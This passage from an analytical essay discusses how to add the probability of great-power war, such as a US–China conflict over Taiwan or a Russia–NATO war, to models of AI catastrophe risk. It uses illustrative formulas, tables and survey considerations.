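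McGuire's analysis adds 0.9 percentage points for nuclear war, calculated by multiplying a 37% chance of invasion, a 50% chance that the United States then fights and a 5% chance that the fighting turns nuclear. The total is about 1.5 points. McGuire acknowledges that the numbers about cooperation are made up.

The two parts of the sum may not be comparable. The 0.9 points are adjusted for the 63% chance that China does not invade, but the 0.64 points appear to be conditional on an invasion. If so, the second figure should be about 0.24 points and the total just under 1.2. An invasion that stopped chip production at TSMC would also slow AI, but McGuire and Ottinger count only the end of cooperation, which increases the risk.

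Hostility between great powers could also affect AI without a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States can already threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, for example with a cyberattack, and this threat might discourage governments from starting projects that others would find alarming. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a similar situation and doubts that it would stay stable. Each state would need to be able to see its rivals' progress and interfere with it. Security at the projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for foreign governments to get in. If the arrangement did work, the threat of conflict would slow AI in peacetime, and a model that counts only wars would leave out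 this effect.

### Why war could raise or lower the risk

A war might change the risk from AI by cutting the supply of chips, speeding up military use, weakening safety work or ending international cooperation. Only the loss of chips clearly tends to lower risk, mainly by delaying the most capable systems.

The case for greater danger is plausible, but few numbers support it. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a war would presumably intensify both effects. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that wars smaller than great-power wars could lead governments to deploy AI systems hastily, give those systems more power and notice problems later. They acknowledge that this depends on how much speed and capability governments lose by adopting safety measures,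 and that armed forces also want systems that behave predictably. They chose not to quantify the risk of losing control of AI, because the numbers would look more precise than the evidence allows.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe by a given date is 5% without a war, and that each effect of a war multiplies this chance by the amount shown.

| Effect of the war | US–China war over Taiwan | War between Russia and NATO |
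|---|---|---|
| Loss of chips | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Faster military use | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Weaker safety work | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Less US–China cooperation | × 1.3 | × 1 |
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 5.9% | 9% |

The war over Taiwan hardly changes the risk, because its effects largely cancel out. If the loss of chips reduced the risk by 70% instead of 50%, the risk would be 3.5%, and the war would appear to make AI safer. The war between Russia and NATO nearly doubles the risk, because the chip factories keep running. A single figure for "great-power war" would average over two wars with very different consequences for AI.

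A risk model with a fixed end date can overstate the benefit of a delay. If a war postpones dangerous AI from 2040 to 2047, a model that ends in 2045 counts the catastrophe as avoided. The delay reduces the eventual risk only if people use the extra years to make AI safer, and a war might leave them less able to do so.

It is also unclear which side would lead in AI after a war over Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States could keep much of its lead in computing power, because China also depends on Taiwan's chips and would lose access to American ones. But the post also discusses a settlement in which China gains better access to Taiwan's chips without an invasion. That could narrow the gap and intensify the race.

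### A formula for adding war to a model

Write W for a great-power war within the period a model covers, and C for an AI catastrophe in the same period. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

P(C) = P(W)P(C|W) + (1 − P(W))P(C|not W),

where P(C|W) is the chance of catastrophe if there is a war and P(C|not W) the chance if there is none. Suppose these two are 10% and 5%. A 5% chance of war then gives a 5.25% chance of catastrophe. Someone who misreads the Atlantic Council's survey and enters 41% gets 7.05%. The chance of war has become eight times as high, but the chance of catastrophe has risen by only about a third.

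The result is often more sensitive to a war's effects than to its probability. With the chance of war fixed at 10%, raising P(C|W) from 2% to 20% increases P(C) from 4.7% to 6.5%. The next table keeps P(C|not W) at 5% and varies the other two inputs.

| Chance of war | P(C) if war means a 2% risk | P(C) if war means a 10% risk | P(C) if war means a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
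| 10% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| 16% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| 41% | 3.8% | 7.1% | 11.2% |

The historical record since 1945 suggests a 6% to 16% chance of great-power war in a decade. Across that range, the middle column changes by only half a point, while the outer columns differ by one to three points. In the left-hand column, a higher chance of war *lowers* the risk from AI. Entering 41% therefore exaggerates whatever effect the modeller already expected a war to have. The remaining input, P(C|not W), has the most influence because peace is much more likely than war. Doubling it to 10% would raise the result for a 10% chance of war from 5.5% to 10%.

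An error in the probability of war matters more when estimating how much preventing war would reduce AI risk. In the formula, ruling out war reduces the chance of catastrophe by P(W) × (P(C|W) − P(C|not W)), which is Ord's measure of a risk factor applied to AI. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with war and 5% without it, the reduction is 0.25 percentage points when the chance of war is 5% and 2.05 points when it is 41%. Someone who misreads the survey would therefore overestimate the benefit for AI safety by a factor of about eight.

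Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's war factor is a special case of the same formula. They assume that transformative AGI by 2043 is only a quarter as likely with a severe war as without one, so the overall chance is its peacetime value multiplied by 1 − 0.75 × P(W). Raising P(W) from 5% to 41% reduces their result by 28%, whatever the values of the other nine steps. A war factor that can only lower the result is reasonable in a model of when AI arrives, because most of the ways war could affect the date involve delay. In a model of catastrophe, using one would mean assuming that war lowers the risk, and whether it does is the most uncertain question.

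### How AI progress could change the chance of war

So far, we have treated the chance of war as a number that a modeller could take from another forecast and insert into an AI risk model. That works only if the chance of war is about the same whether AI advances quickly or slowly, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

AI could provoke a war if one country feared that another was about to gain a decisive advantage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask how Russia's leaders would react if an American company were close to AGI and threatened to wipe out the value of Russia's exports and army. They would otherwise have leaned towards about 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but they raised their estimate of severe war to 40%, mainly for such reasons. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments could each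 believe they would win.

Smaller wars might also become more likely to grow. Kempkey and colleagues express the risk from such wars as a product:

number of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposite sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that leaders defuse).

They expect AI to make escalation more likely and crises harder to defuse, but give no numbers. For illustration, suppose there are 60 smaller wars in a year, close to the 61 state-based conflicts recorded for 2024. Great powers take opposite sides in 10% of them, 1% of those escalate, and leaders defuse 80% of the escalations. The result is 0.012 great-power wars a year, or a chance of about 1.2%. If AI shortened decision times so much that leaders defused only 60%, the chance would double to about 2.4%. A fairly modest decline in crisis management could therefore raise the risk substantially, although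 nobody can measure these shares reliably.

There are also reasons to expect no such war. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction, and that sabotage might not stop a rival's programme. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

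AI might even deter war. The United States and China both need chips from Taiwan, and *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) examines whether such supply-chain chokepoints discourage an attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* urges Washington to use the American AI industry's dependence on the island to make the case for stability, including to Beijing. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed that the prospect of heavy losses deters only leaders who recognise it. Advanced AI could also help governments monitor arms agreements or reduce the misunderstandings that lead to war.

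Governments already treat AI and war as connected. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) at a summit that also covered military matters (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). By the American account, both leaders also want humans involved in military decisions made with AI (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The talks are evidence of a link between AI and war, but they don't show whether AI makes war more or less likely.

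The table of joint probabilities below shows why the direction matters. In every column, the chance of war within some period is 10% and the chance that advanced AI arrives is 40%, so a forecaster who had only those two numbers could not tell the columns apart. The lower rows assume that a catastrophe requires advanced AI, and that if advanced AI arrives, the chance of catastrophe is 20% with a war and 10% without one.

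| | War and AI independent | AI provokes war | War delays AI, or AI deters war |
|---|---|---|---|
| War and advanced AI | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| War without advanced AI | 6% | 3% | 9% |
| Peace and advanced AI | 36% | 33% | 39% |
| Peace without advanced AI | 54% | 57% | 51% |
| Chance of war if advanced AI arrives | 10% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| P(C\|W) | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| P(C\|not W) | 4% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| P(C) | 4.4% | 4.7% | 4.1% |

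The overall risk hardly changes, but P(C|W) ranges from 2% to 14%. In the last column, war appears to make a catastrophe less likely (2% against 4.3%), even though it doubles the danger wherever advanced AI exists. This happens because most wars in that column occur in worlds without advanced AI. Two experts who give very different values for P(C|W) may therefore agree about how dangerous wartime AI would be and disagree only about whether advanced AI would exist during or after the war.

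The table also shows that the formula can overstate the value of preventing war. In the middle column, ruling out war appears to reduce the risk by about 1 percentage point. But some of the difference between 14% and 3.7% exists because AI caused the wars, and preventing a war would not remove the AI. If peace left AI progress unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would be 10% of 40%, or 4%, a reduction of only 0.7 points.

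### Entering a war probability in practice

A modeller should first choose the event that would cause the effect in question, and that event may not be a great-power war. The number of soldiers killed is almost irrelevant to the supply of chips. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, cutting off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chip factories need. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) nevertheless judged that even a long closure probably wouldn't derail the expansion of computing power, because TSMC spends under 3% of its revenue on electricity and chipmakers could outbid other buyers of helium.

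A blockade of Taiwan might do serious damage to AI even if it killed hardly anyone. In the Bloomberg Economics model, a blockade cuts the output of advanced electronics by 60%, compared with 75% (outside China) in a full war between the United States and China. Suppose the chance of such a war is 10% and the chance of a blockade without one is 15%. The expected loss of output is then 7.5 points from war and 9 points from blockade, so a model that included only war would leave out more than half of the total. A survey question about a Chinese attack on Taiwan is more relevant to estimating this loss than one about a world war, while a question about war between great powers is more relevant to estimating the pressure to deploy AI weapons quickly.

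The probability also has to cover the same period as the model. If the yearly risk is constant, a 6% to 16% chance of great-power war per decade becomes about 12% to 29% over twenty years and 2% to 7% over four. Someone who expects advanced AI by 2030 should therefore give less weight to a war that interrupts its development than someone who expects it in the 2040s, because a war that starts after AI has arrived can't delay its arrival. The periods are easy to mix up. The forecasters whom McGuire and Ottinger cite gave a 37% chance of an invasion of Taiwan within ten years. Manifold's traders gave the same 37% for an invasion before 2030, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. Their forecast covered less than five years, so it implies at least twice the yearly risk.

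A range is better than a single figure for each input. If the conditional probabilities were known exactly, the average of the range for war would be enough to calculate the average risk, because P(C) changes in proportion to P(W). But the inputs may rise and fall together, for example if very fast AI progress makes war both more likely and more dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance that P(W) is 6% and P(C|W) is 2%, or that P(W) is 16% and P(C|W) is 20%. The average risk is then 6.1%, whereas entering the average of each input gives 5.7%.

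The conditional probabilities need much more attention. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed theirs, and McGuire made some up. Survey organisers could ask experts and forecasters for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2045 if the United States and China fight before 2030, and the chance if they don't. They could ask the same about a blockade of Taiwan and a war between Russia and NATO. Williams and colleagues asked such questions about nuclear catastrophe in their 2024 survey, which is a useful precedent.

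The organisers would have to say whether respondents should count only the effects of the fighting, or also what a war would reveal about how fast AI had been advancing. They would also need respondents who understand both war and AI, because superforecasters have underestimated AI progress. Kempkey and colleagues reasonably worry about false precision, but leaving the effect of war out of a model for this reason amounts to estimating that war makes no difference to the risk.

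Finally, the modeller should report whether the conclusion changes anywhere in the range. Suppose a funder concerned only with AI will support work on preventing war if ruling out war would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by at least one percentage point. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with a war and 5% without one, a 6% to 16% chance of war gives a reduction of 0.3 to 0.8 points, so the funder would not support the work at any point in the range. Entering 41% as the chance of war would wrongly reverse that decision. If the chance of catastrophe with a war is 20% instead, the reduction is 0.9 to 2.4 points, and the funder would support the work across nearly the whole range. This funder would learn more from better estimates of how a war would affect AI than from another survey of the chance of war.
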